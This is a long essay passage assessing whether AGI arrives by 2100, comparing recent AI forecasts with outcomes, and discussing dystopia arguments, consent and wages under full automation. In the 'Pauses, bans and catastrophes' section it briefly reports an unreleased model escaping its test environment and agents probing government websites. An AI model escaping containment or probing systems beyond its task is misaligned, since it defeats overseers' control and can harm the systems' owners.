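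If they are right, that is strong evidence against AGI by 2030, because little time is left to invent a different method, scale it up and sell the result. It is much weaker evidence against AGI by 2100. To illustrate with invented numbers, if current methods can lead to AGI, there might be a 30% chance that they do so by 2030 and a 95% chance by 2100. If they can't, there might be a 2% chance that some new method does so by 2030 and a 70% chance by 2100.

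| Chance that current methods can lead to AGI | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 82.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 72.5% |

Someone who comes to share LeCun's doubts moves from the top row to the bottom one, which cuts her forecast for 2030 by more than two-thirds and her forecast for 2100 by about an eighth.

The 70% is the weak point in this reply. If the largest research effort in the field's history failed, that would suggest the problem is harder than it looked, which would make a new method seem less likely too. With 50% instead of 70%, the bottom right figure falls to about 55%. But 2100 is 74 years away, which is a long time in this field. In 1952, 74 years before 2026, the workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name was still four years off. LeCun himself has founded a company to develop an alternative to current methods. HLMI is also likely by 2100 according to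 the AI Impacts surveys, so many researchers probably doubt current methods but still expect AGI this century.

"Current methods" are also hard to define because they keep changing. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures for how well its models predict text after pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little on this measure. On his reading, OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before they answer. Pre-training then began to improve again. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, but Zvi doubts this. If the curve is right, a 2023 forecast that pre-training was about to stall was correct for nearly three years,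 but AI improved rapidly anyway because developers found other methods that worked.

### Pauses, bans and catastrophes

In 2026 leading companies paused or delayed some of their own work for safety. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its closed test environment. OpenAI paused training again, for the second time in three months, after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways in September, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October. Anthropic then postponed pre-training of its next flagship model from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*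 (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress on security was too slow.

These pauses were partial and lasted weeks. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. To keep AGI from arriving before 2100, a halt would have to cover every country able to build it and last through many changes of government, while the necessary computing power probably became cheaper and easier to hide.

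A halt could nevertheless become permanent without anyone planning it. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree not to exceed a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better. If they never manage to, the limit would stay in place indefinitely. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that people at OpenAI and Anthropic are also debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies. Neither company has adopted this as a general policy. If they did, HLMI could arrive on schedule without AGI in LEAP's sense, which requires the system to be on sale.

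A catastrophe would prevent AGI before 2100 only if it ended advanced research for the rest of the century. If the yearly risk of such an event were one in a thousand, the total risk over 74 years would be about 7%, and at two in a thousand about 14%. Only the years before AGI count, so someone who expects AGI in the 2040s should subtract much less from the probability that it arrives.

### Ways the answer could be "no"

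The objections above, together with the differences between definitions, give at least seven ways for 2100 to come without AGI:

- Machines can do everything, but people remain cheaper for some of the work.
- Machines take over most tasks and never master the last few, which is enough to fail a definition that includes the word "every".
- Current methods reach their limit, investors leave, and nobody finds a replacement in time.
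- Governments cap AI below the level of AGI, and the cap holds for decades.
- Companies build AGI and never sell it.
- Specialised machines do every job so well that nobody bothers to build a general one.
- A war, a pandemic or another disaster, perhaps one caused by a lesser AI, ends the research.

In some of these cases the world would look much as it would with AGI. If specialised machines did every job, for instance, the only thing missing would be a system that meets LEAP's definition. A society in which machines did 95% of work would have most of the problems that the later sections describe. The 20% chance that LEAP's panellists give to "no" therefore includes futures in which life changes substantially.

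### How recent forecasts turned out

Many forecasts about 2025 and 2026 can now be checked, unlike forecasts about 2100. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared such forecasts with results up to October 2026. He also wrote *The case for AGI by 2030*, so he is not a neutral judge, but he includes his own errors. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

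Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, analysed a different set of forecasts. For a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of them had heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. As a group, they were far more bullish than researchers in general, with half expecting HLMI by 2030.

The table gives the main results from both. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. METR's 80% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

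| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd, August 2025: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath | AI Digest survey: 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | LEAP experts: 14% in 2026; Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 33% (Forecasting Research Institute) or 53% by end of 2025 (Todd) |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
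| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | AI Digest survey: 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | AI Digest survey: 62% by end of 2025 | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate, OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | AI Digest survey: $16 billion by end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
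| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | AI Digest survey: 2% by end of 2025 | About 0.6% |

Todd's title goes too far. The AI Digest forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. He is on firmer ground with revenue, which even they underestimated by nearly half. (His own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.)

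Some of these tests are small. Of the two scores for LiveCodeBench Pro, the institute's 33% is five problems solved out of 15, so each problem is worth almost seven points. Both scores are more than double what LEAP's experts expected for 2026.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he wrongly guessed that it would slow halfway back to the older trend. He also misread what a low score implies. When ability grows steadily on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so models can go from barely scoring on a benchmark to nearly solving it in a couple of years.

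### The forecast for a famous mathematical problem

The largest forecasting error is in mathematics. Todd reports that the median researcher in the December 2024 AI Impacts survey expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved a Millennium Prize Problem. The proof in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is meant to show that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. The company published a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians have not confirmed the written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of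 Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the written proof. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the one in the paper.

There is much less doubt about a second problem, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of it that he had found with the company's model Claude. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof establishes the standard statement and that several independently written checkers accept it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks and found no errors. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also offers a draft explanation for human readers, which so far assumes thirteen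 steps without proof.

Whether AI "solved" the hypothesis depends on how much credit goes to Alpöge. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that he steered the search for about six weeks and admits that Claude far surpassed him in the final stages. The Clay Mathematics Institute will not award its prize until the solution has been published, at least two years have passed, and it is generally accepted. But LEAP's question required only substantial help from AI. The median expert had given this a 60% chance of happening by 2040, and it seems to have happened 14 years before then.

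This does not show that forecasts of AGI are wrong by a similar margin. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, so a system can make millions of attempts and keep what works. Nobody can check a legal strategy or a kitchen renovation that way. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics will still struggle to plan a wedding. It also mentions a rival 900-page proof, written by Alessandro Maria Masullo without AI, which mathematicians are still examining. If that proof is correct, a person was able to solve the problem without AI in the same year.

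### Predictions that came too early

Company leaders have often erred in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by August, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The other four were wrong. Elon Musk had predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei that AI would write 90% of code that year, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Five predictions chosen for their prominence can't measure anyone's accuracy, but they show that people close to the technology can be badly wrong about how soon it will replace workers.

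Todd finds that developments which company leaders promised within six months generally took six to 18. *AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which AI advances to superintelligence within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measured the error in their own scenario more carefully. They found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July 2026 they revised that estimate to about 75%. At that rate, three years of the scenario would take four.

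Large effects of AI on growth and employment have not yet appeared. Most forecasters did not expect them by now, and neither did Todd. But Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, finds their absence increasingly puzzling, because the people who predicted much better AI were right. Slow adoption may explain it, as it did with electricity, or the systems may be less useful at work than their test scores suggest.

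Naam has the best evidence for the second explanation. Using figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own research staff, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist in the field may be up to ten times as fast. A task that counts as an hour on METR's scale might therefore take the company's own engineer six minutes. After allowing for the full factor of ten, the benchmark estimates would still be three or four times as long as those for real work, a gap of about two doublings. Naam also argues that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. If that continues, it would matter more than the gap itself, but four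 months is a short period on which to base a trend.

### From benchmark scores to 2100

Even Naam's figures are compatible with AGI this century. Going from tasks of 16 minutes to tasks that take a working year, about 2,000 hours, requires roughly 13 doublings. That would take until 2039 at one doubling a year, and until around 2091 at one every five years, which is far slower than any recent trend. A forecaster who thinks the optimists overestimate the speed of progress by a factor of five or ten therefore need not change her answer about 2100 much, although AGI involves more than long tasks and the trend could stop altogether.

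For the same reason, good news on benchmarks shouldn't raise the probability much. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2100 an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, and thinks the fast progress of the past two years was one and a half times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by then as in one where it doesn't. Her odds rise to 6 to 1, or 86%. They would rise much further only if fast progress were rare in worlds without AGI, and it isn't rare in most of the seven cases listed above. A treaty or a war, for example, could stop AI as easily after a decade of record scores as after a decade of poor ones.

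We can't yet tell from people's skill at forecasting benchmarks whose long-range forecasts to trust, either. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the 2025 results slightly better than people who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has too few resolved forecasts to tell who is well calibrated, and hardly any of those forecasts looked decades ahead.

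In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 they could not. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra compared trends in computing power with estimates of what a brain-like system would need, and arrived at a date in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten now considers her date about twenty years too late, although her account of what would drive progress has held up well. Events have not refuted her date, and the newer forecasts used to judge it may be wrong themselves.

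## The claim that even a successful transition could end badly

Many warnings about AGI concern machines that escape control. Another group of writers worries about what happens if the machines do as they are told. Their arguments differ in detail, but most of them fit a common pattern:

1. AGI makes human work unnecessary.
2. People's income, political weight and sense of purpose rest largely on other people needing them.
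3. Nothing equally secure is likely to replace that need.
4. The change is hard to undo.
5. So the outcome may be bad even though the machines obey.

A successful transition could end badly without anyone intending harm. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick argues that AI working as intended will gradually erode liberal democracy, perhaps irreversibly, even if it improves material well-being in the near term. Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, has a grievance because he found his own works in AI companies' training data, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

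*AGI will not make labor worthless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people have feared for centuries that machines would take their work. So far, other work has always turned up. But the power loom replaced weavers and not clerks, whereas by definition there is no task that people do better or more cheaply than HLMI. Premise 1 is much more doubtful for AGI as LEAP defines it, because that AGI need not be cheaper than people.

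*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, another essay on the forum, gives a reason for premise 2. When machines replace labour, production depends more on things like factories and data centres and less on people, so society has less incentive to look after them. Pensioners are only weak evidence against this. Most do no paid work, yet in rich democracies they have steady incomes and a good deal of political influence. But they live on claims they built up while working, in countries where most adults still work, whereas the argument is about a whole population whose labour is not needed.

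The dispute over premise 3 is mostly about taxes. Sam Altman has proposed a tax on capital to pay everyone a basic income. *The benevolence of the butcher* objects that this relies on the goodwill of whoever controls AGI, because striking is pointless when nobody wants the workers' labour. But states collect taxes by threat of force, and in a democracy voters choose who runs the state. The disagreement is therefore about whether votes keep their power once voters have no other leverage.

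Premise 4 partly follows from the two before it. Societies correct many of their mistakes because the people who suffer from them can strike, emigrate, vote or revolt. If AGI weakens those means, mistakes will last longer. Someone who thinks voting alone would be enough to correct mistakes should therefore doubt both premises 3 and 4.

### A test for dystopia

The conclusion is only that the outcome may be "bad", but critics often go further and call it dystopian. That word is useful in an argument only if it excludes some unpleasant futures. Here a dystopia is a lasting state that most of those living in it would have good reason to reject. A decade of mass unemployment followed by a decent settlement is not a dystopia, because it doesn't last. A society that treats a small minority terribly may be deeply unjust, but it isn't a dystopia by this definition either. A society can be a dystopia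 even if its members don't reject it, since people who cheer a dictator because informers are watching still have good reason to want him gone.

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) is a hard case for this definition because nearly everyone in it is content. The World State grows embryos in bottles and stunts most of them to suit simple jobs. It teaches children in their sleep to like their place in society, and gives adults a drug for any remaining sadness. The system has lasted for centuries, and its rulers suppress any science that might upset it. Whether it meets the definition depends only on whether its citizens have good reason to reject it.

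Whether the citizens of Huxley's *Brave New World* live well depends on what makes a life good. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes three main theories. If only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, the citizens' lives have little wrong with them. If a good life means getting what one wants, they also seem to do well. If knowledge, friendship and beauty matter in themselves, their lives are missing much that is good.

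The second theory supports the World State less than it seems to, because the state produced the wants it satisfies. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that future people could similarly engineer their own and their children's preferences so that mediocre circumstances would satisfy them. We could not learn whether their society had served them well or damaged them by asking if they were happy, since they would give the same answer either way.

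A fairer test is what people would choose if they knew how they had come to be content and were free to leave. Huxley puts two of his characters in roughly this position. Mustapha Mond, as a young physicist, chose a career among the rulers over exile on an island where he could have continued his research. Helmholtz Watson, a frustrated writer, accepts exile quite cheerfully. But most citizens could never make this choice, because the state starved them of oxygen before birth to keep them from wanting more than it meant to give them. That is a good reason to reject their society, so the world of *Brave New World* meets the definition unless pleasant experience is all that matters.

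This reasoning can be abused. A devout person might say that contented atheists have good reason to reject their lives, and an atheist might say the same of contented monks. It seems safest to overrule people's own view of their lives only when somebody has deliberately damaged their judgement or hidden the alternatives from them.

People in Huxley's world still work, though. Mond explains that the state could easily cut the lower castes' working day to three or four hours. It tried this in Ireland, found that people became restless and took more of the drug, and has held back labour-saving inventions ever since.

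### Can a best case be a dystopia?

A natural objection is that a dystopian best case is a contradiction, because if people were miserable or powerless, the best case would include a remedy.

This is correct as a point about words, but the three versions of the best case include different remedies. The minimal version has no remedy for lost work, power or purpose, so all five steps of the argument can apply to it. The shared version gives everyone a good living, which answers the worry about income, but it doesn't restore anyone's political influence or sense of being needed.

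The objection is nearly right in the full best case, where those in power remain accountable, because people who found their lives intolerable could vote for something else. A dystopia would then require either a problem that voting can't fix or a majority that chooses the dystopia. Lack of purpose may be a problem that voting can't fix, since a parliament can create jobs but can't make them necessary. A majority could choose a dystopia by gradually approving the kind of engineered contentment that Huxley described.

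AGI might find remedies for these problems, but only if its operators wanted them solved. Even then, some of the problems are conflicts over who gets to decide, which more intelligence would not resolve.

### Why a very good future may be a narrow target

MacAskill and Moorhouse, philosophers at the research organisation Forethought, make a broader argument that doesn't depend on work. They argue that humanity is very unlikely to reach a "eutopia", a future at least 90% as good as the best it could feasibly achieve, if nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to aim for one. Their reason is that one serious flaw can remove most of a future's value.

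People may not notice the flaw in their own society. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishments, and that many didn't see these as wrong. They think factory farming may be a comparable flaw today. A rich and free future society could make equally large mistakes about how many people there should be, what makes a life go well, or how to share resources in space. Often there is no safe choice. For example, if digital minds have moral status, treating them as property could be a catastrophe, but if they get full voting rights and multiply quickly, humans could lose control of their own society.

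Suppose each of these issues has a score between 0 and 1, and the value of the future is the product of the scores. If society scored 80% on each of ten independent issues, the future would have about 11% of its possible value (0.8¹⁰). To reach half of the possible value, society would have to score about 93% on each issue, and to reach 90% of it, about 99%.

In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, the scores are random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Their results match a model with five factors, in which the average future gets about 3% of the maximum and a future better than three-quarters of the others gets 3.4%. Only about one in a thousand reaches 48%.

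On this scale, a future is worth 11% of the best one if getting it for certain is exactly as good as an 11% chance of the best and an 89% chance of near-term extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people, with no war and hardly any suffering among animals. In their summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), they admit that intuition strongly favours a guarantee of this over a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction, but they conclude that the intuition is mistaken. Readers who trust the intuition more than they trust the model can reasonably conclude that the model is wrong.

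One objection to multiplying is that good things can make up for each other. If the factors add instead, ten scores of 80% give a future worth 80%. Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplication by comparing the future to a person's life, which can go well in every respect except for chronic pain and still fall far short of the best lives. But if we measure a life the way they measure a future, saying that the pain halves its value means that living on with it is no better than a coin toss between a painless life and immediate death. Many people in chronic pain would presumably refuse that bet.

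Another objection is that the factors are probably not independent. A society that is good at noticing its mistakes would tend to do well on many factors at once. Moorhouse pointed out in the comments on the summary that correlation can greatly raise the expected value of the future even if no factor's average improves. In the model with five random factors, the expected value is 1/32 (about 3%) if the factors are independent and 1/6 (about 17%) if they always move together.

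Carl Shulman, a researcher who also commented there, questioned the practical conclusion. He argued that if the future is this fragile, fixing some of the factors still ends in failure because others remain wrong. He thinks there is more to gain in worlds where things would mostly go right unless a catastrophe, such as a permanent dictatorship, prevented it. MacAskill answered that how much fixing some factors helps depends on how many there are. With a hundred factors at 80% each, perfecting ten would still leave the future at about two billionths of the maximum. With five, perfecting just one would raise it from 33% to 41%.

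Moorhouse and MacAskill also make an argument that doesn't rely on multiplying. On some moral views, value grows in proportion to the resources people put to good use, without limit. By their count, humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only a 20-billionth of what was possible. Other views put a ceiling on value. If good and bad things have separate ceilings, low enough for one happy solar system to count as mostly great, then one solar system's worth of suffering is enough to spoil a future that spans every star humanity could reach. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling avoids this, but then a million galaxies of misery and a million of happiness could cancel out, and adding a single happy solar system would make the whole future near-ideal. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible,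 and it is, but many people will find the conclusions of the views they prefer no easier to accept.

Even if the target is narrow, a future that misses it need not be a dystopia. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warned against thinking of a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one as barren. Such a future might be far better than today's world, and its joys would be real. People living in the common-sense utopia would have no good reason to reject it just because a greater civilisation had been possible.

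In the same thread, a reader asked why society should aim at a target it will probably miss when it could steadily improve on the present. Moorhouse accepted that trying to maximise the chance of a great future could justify terrible gambles, such as handing all power to one group and hoping it chooses well, though he does not recommend this. He hopes that aiming for a great future and improving steadily mostly call for the same actions, including preventing the concentration of power.

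Digital minds are the main exception. The definition of dystopia refers to most of those living in a society, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that digital beings could vastly outnumber humans. If these beings can suffer and their owners can treat them however they like, a world that is delightful for every human could be a dystopia for most of its inhabitants. The full best case would allow this if "everyone" meant only humans. Whether digital minds could suffer at all is an open question.

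### Change without consent

People might also object to AGI because they weren't asked for their consent. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, an essay posted on the online forum LessWrong in spring 2023, argues that building AGI risks everyone's life on a bet that most people never agreed to. Even if the bet succeeds, the essay argues, AGI would spread its creator's values and change the world in ways that many people don't want. Some of those people, and some nuclear-armed states, might then use extreme measures to stop it.

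The essay compares this to drugging a short-sighted stranger in an alley and correcting his eyesight. He has a complaint even if he wakes up with perfect vision, because someone made the choice for him. The essay also lists five possible creators of an aligned AGI: an authoritarian state, a profit-driven company, an ideologue, a well-meaning person with blind spots, and a well-meaning person who somehow satisfies everyone's preferences as well as possible. Only the last is clearly good news, and it is probably the hardest to achieve.

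In the essay's main thought experiment, someone is about to press a red button that will launch an aligned AGI. First, all eight billion people file past, hear what will happen, and get a chance to shoot that person without punishment. The essay guesses that the person would be dead before the hundredth visitor. It may well be right that someone would shoot eventually, but that would show little about what most people want. Someone would also have shot to stop vaccination or votes for women, and if only one person in a million were willing to shoot, that would still be 8,000 people.

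A commenter on the essay made a related objection, that the basic argument applies equally to industrialisation. Industrialisation also transformed the lives of people who had not agreed to it, and stopping it might have done more harm than good. He added that if Google built an AGI that did only what Google wanted, another company could sell one that did what its customers wanted, and people would buy that instead.

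The essay's author replied that AGI differs from earlier tools because an army of aligned AGIs would not mutiny. A human army needs to trust its leaders and can turn on them, which limits what any ruler can do with it. He conceded that he had mostly been thinking of a very fast transition in which one creator wins everything, and that the danger would be less dramatic if progress were slower. This concession matters because, with several competing systems, no single creator's values need prevail.

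Another commenter argued that the real aggression would be to withhold AGI from people who are dying of diseases it could cure, and that anyone who dislikes the new world can live apart from it, as the Amish do. People don't consent to illness or to having to work for a living, so there is no special reason to treat the present as the default. But opting out is harder than it sounds. According to the essay, a person could live without the internet in 1990, but by 2023 would have had trouble finding a job or a home without it. Many people also care about what kind of society surrounds them, and opting out wouldn't change that society.

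The author would prefer powerful specialised tools that help human workers without replacing them, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins. One reply was that a ban on AGI would be unstable because every country would have a reason to denounce the technology in public and build it in secret.

An objection to lack of consent is about how a change comes about, and it can be justified even if the result is good. The man in the alley was wronged, but he would have no reason to give up his new eyesight. The argument shows that AGI would lead to a dystopia only if most people would still have good reason to reject the new world once they were living in it. Accountable government would help, since people who never agreed to the change could at least vote to alter what followed.

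## Work and income when machines can do every job

Past automation left people with other work to do, and wages in industrial countries have risen many times over in the past two centuries. Whether AGI would break that pattern depends on why wages rose.

### How automation has raised wages

Suppose a dressmaker spends ten hours on a dress, eight sewing and two cutting and fitting, and sells it for $200. She earns $20 an hour. Then she gets a machine that does the sewing for $10 a dress, so she can finish five dresses in ten hours. Even if competition pushes the price down to $80, she makes $350 after paying for the machine, or $35 an hour. Her cutting and fitting have become more valuable because every dress still needs them and no machine can do them.

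Unless customers buy five times as many dresses, some dressmakers have to find other work. In the past they usually could, because dresses became cheaper and customers spent the savings on other things that took human effort.

Investment has raised wages too, as Trammell and Patel explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. A worker with two hands gets little use out of a third hammer. So as owners buy more equipment, each new piece earns less, and the people who can operate it become more valuable. This is the standard explanation for why capital owners' share of income in rich countries has stayed fairly steady, at 20% to 40%.

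A machine that meets the HLMI standard would also cut and fit more cheaply than the dressmaker. She would have no task left that only people can do. New machines would not need operators either, so buying more of them would no longer make workers scarce.

### The ceiling on wages

When AI can do a job as well as a person, pay for that job cannot stay above the cost of the computing for long. Suppose someone charges $50 for a task that takes her an hour. Once AI does it equally well for $5, she has to charge about $5 or lose her customers. If the cost of the AI falls to $0.50, she can charge only about $0.50 an hour, or $1,000 for a working year of 2,000 hours. Habit, licensing rules or a shortage of chips can keep her price higher for a while.

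Whether she is poorer depends on what $0.50 buys. If AI had cut every price by 99%, she would be as well off as before. But suppose she used to spend half her pay on rent, which hasn't changed, and half on goods that now cost a hundredth as much. The things she used to buy with an hour's pay now cost $25.25, and she earns $0.50 an hour. People become poorer when AI cuts their wages by a larger percentage than it cuts the prices of the things they need, and land is one of the hardest things to make cheaper.

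Comparative advantage, which is often cited in reply, would always give people something to trade, but it wouldn't guarantee that they could live on the proceeds. For example, a robot might rent for $5 an hour and be able to draft 100 contracts or clean ten houses in that time, while a person could draft one contract or clean one house. The robot is better at both, but it gives up ten contracts for every house it cleans, and the person gives up only one. It therefore makes sense for the person to clean and the robot to draft. But hiring the robot to clean a house costs $0.50, so the person can't charge more than that for an hour's work.

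### A small share of a large economy

The labour share is the part of national income that people earn from work rather than from owning capital. It can collapse without anyone's pay falling. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them to workers, a labour share of 60%. If output grows to 2,000 units and total pay stays at 60, the labour share falls to 3%. Even if total pay doubles to 120, the share is only 6%.

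Trammell compares this to Italians' place in the world economy in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026). The rest of the world combined earns far more than Italians do, but they still earn more than they would if they were the only people on Earth.

A falling share of income can still hurt people whose pay is steady, because they compete with everyone else for whatever remains scarce. If the owners of machines receive 97% of income and want the same land or city flats, they will outbid people who live on wages.

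### Two models of full automation

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens to wages in the long run if AGI can do every kind of work, including physical work, with enough computing, and if the supply of computing grows without limit. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

He separates "bottleneck" work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which doesn't. Energy, logistics and science are likely bottlenecks, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. Computers end up doing bottleneck work of every kind, because otherwise the fixed number of people would hold back the rest of the economy. People may keep doing some supplementary work, but only because it pays too little to be worth automating.

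In this model, people who compete directly with machines earn a wage of W = A × C, where A is the income from each unit of computing and C is the amount of computing that could replace an hour of their most demanding work. People who do supplementary work that machines don't do earn less. Since output grows with computing and C does not, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Restrepo also finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Suppose a representative 1% of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced what they used to produce. In a competitive economy, the move could not raise total output, so these workers must already add at least as much where they are, and their pay equals what they add. Restrepo concedes that the argument fails if production needs other scarce things, such as land, because the zone would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. He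 replies that wages and land rents together would still rise, and that people own land too, though this would do little to help tenants.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, get a bleaker result. They divide work into tiny tasks, rank them by how much computing each requires, and assume that doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing less of another. As computing improves, machines become able to do harder tasks. Wages then depend on a race. Automation crowds people into fewer tasks, while investment in machines makes those tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

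| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then recover from about the ninth year |

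In both AGI scenarios, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year, fast enough to become twenty times as large in about 18 years.

In a calculation using Korinek and Suh's published model settings, the wage for an hour of work falls from about 1.4 units of output at the start to 0.5 after the collapse, a drop of nearly two-thirds. The drop comes before machines can do everything. People initially provide about 18% of the economy's capacity for doing tasks. Unless investment adds more machines, some people have to compete with machines directly once fewer than 18% of tasks are left that only people can do, and that competition sets everyone's wage.

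This result is consistent with Restrepo's, although the two seem to conflict. Restrepo's economy before AGI has no computing or other machinery, so his model guarantees only that people will earn at least what they could produce without either. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation equals the wage before any automation. Today's workers earn far more than that because they have machines to work with, so wages could fall far below present levels without violating Restrepo's guarantee.

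Both results assume that technology does not otherwise improve. Korinek and Suh find that wages rise along with other incomes if AI also speeds up invention. Scarce minerals or land lower wages. When such a fixed resource takes 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. Whether people would earn more or less than they do now therefore depends largely on whether invention raises wages faster than scarce resources reduce them.

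### How long scarce computing could protect wages

AGI might exist for years before there are enough chips to replace everyone. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, all computers together match 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Computing capacity would have to grow by a factor of 80,000 to 8 million to match eight billion people. It grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and 2023, and at that pace the required growth would take roughly 26 to 37 years.

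The protection would probably end sooner. Many tasks need far less computing than a brain uses, and chips would go first to the work where they save the most money. But even a partial shortage of chips would help. Restrepo finds that if chips are the limit, automation is gradual and total wages rise throughout. If chips are plentiful and the limit is knowing how to automate a job, people can lose the premium on a skill as soon as somebody finds the method. An interpreter could lose it within months.

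### Who owns the machines

If most income goes to owners, it matters a great deal who they are. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

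They expect the result to be worse than 0.75, because people hold different assets. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% own no shares. The poorer half of the population has about half of its wealth in housing, and old suburban houses aren't useful in a robot factory. Many of the most promising AI companies are private, so small investors can't buy shares in them.

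The gap could then keep growing. If two families start with equal fortunes, and one fortune grows by 12% a year and the other by 10%, the first family is about six times as rich after a century. In the past, large-scale saving by the rich lowered the return on capital and raised wages, which limited the gap. Full automation would remove that limit, and a family that spent its fortune would have no way to earn it back.

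Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up. They have grown faster than rich ones in recent decades by giving workers better equipment and methods. If labour no longer matters, Trammell and Patel expect each country's income to stay roughly proportional to the capital it started with.

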